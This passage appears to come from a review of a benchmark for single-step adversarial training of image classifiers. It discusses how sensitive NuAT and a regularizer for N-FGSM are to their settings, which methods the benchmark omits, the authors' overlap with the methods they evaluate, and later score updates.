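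Lin and colleagues' regularizer improved N-FGSM by almost five points at 32/255. At the benchmark's smaller budget of 8/255, adding it lowered robust accuracy from 47.77% to 47.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.86% to 22.74% on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM rarely suffers catastrophic overfitting at 8/255, so there is little for the regularizer to prevent.

A shared schedule is not enough for a fair comparison if some methods run with unsuitable settings. NuAT's results, for example, depend on its weight setting rather than on the schedule. It ranked first among the single-step methods on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, with 14.41% under AutoAttack. The SORA group found that NuAT's usual weight of 4 makes training collapse on datasets with many classes. Lowering it to 1 gave 22.19% on CIFAR-100 with the same network. Pan saw the same sensitivity in a related method, which scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 with a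 weight of 4 and about 26% with a weight of 1.

### Missing methods, authorship and updates

The benchmark leaves out MultiGrad and three methods with adaptive step sizes (ATAS, ATSS and SORA). The SORA comparison includes ATAS but not FGSM-PGI, FGSM-UAP or LIET, so neither study compares ATAS with the strongest methods in the benchmark.

Chao Pan is the first author of the benchmark, FGSM-UAP and LIET, and Xin Yao is a co-author of all three. Researchers usually know how to tune their own methods well, and Pan and Yao do not explain how they chose the settings for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, LIET's lead over FGSM-PGI is 0.10 points, which is too small to be meaningful with three seeds. Its leads of 0.35 and 0.33 points on the other datasets are larger than the variation between seeds, but better settings for FGSM-PGI could plausibly eliminate them. The code, settings and results are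 public, so other groups can test this.

The published scores have not changed since April 2026. Pan and Yao's public results page listed 15 methods in May, and the released results that Pan reused in November match the original paper. The November paper adds a missing score of 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, for N-FGSM with Lin and colleagues' regularizer on Tiny ImageNet. Two runs at about 17.0% and 0.5% would produce these figures. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a network that gives every image the same label scores 0.5%.

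The other addition, Pan's own method with weight resets, reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly more than weight-averaged PGD training on both. The comparison is not quite even, because Pan tuned the weights of the two loss terms separately for each dataset, apparently by comparing AutoAttack scores on the test images, but reused the other methods' published scores without retuning those methods.
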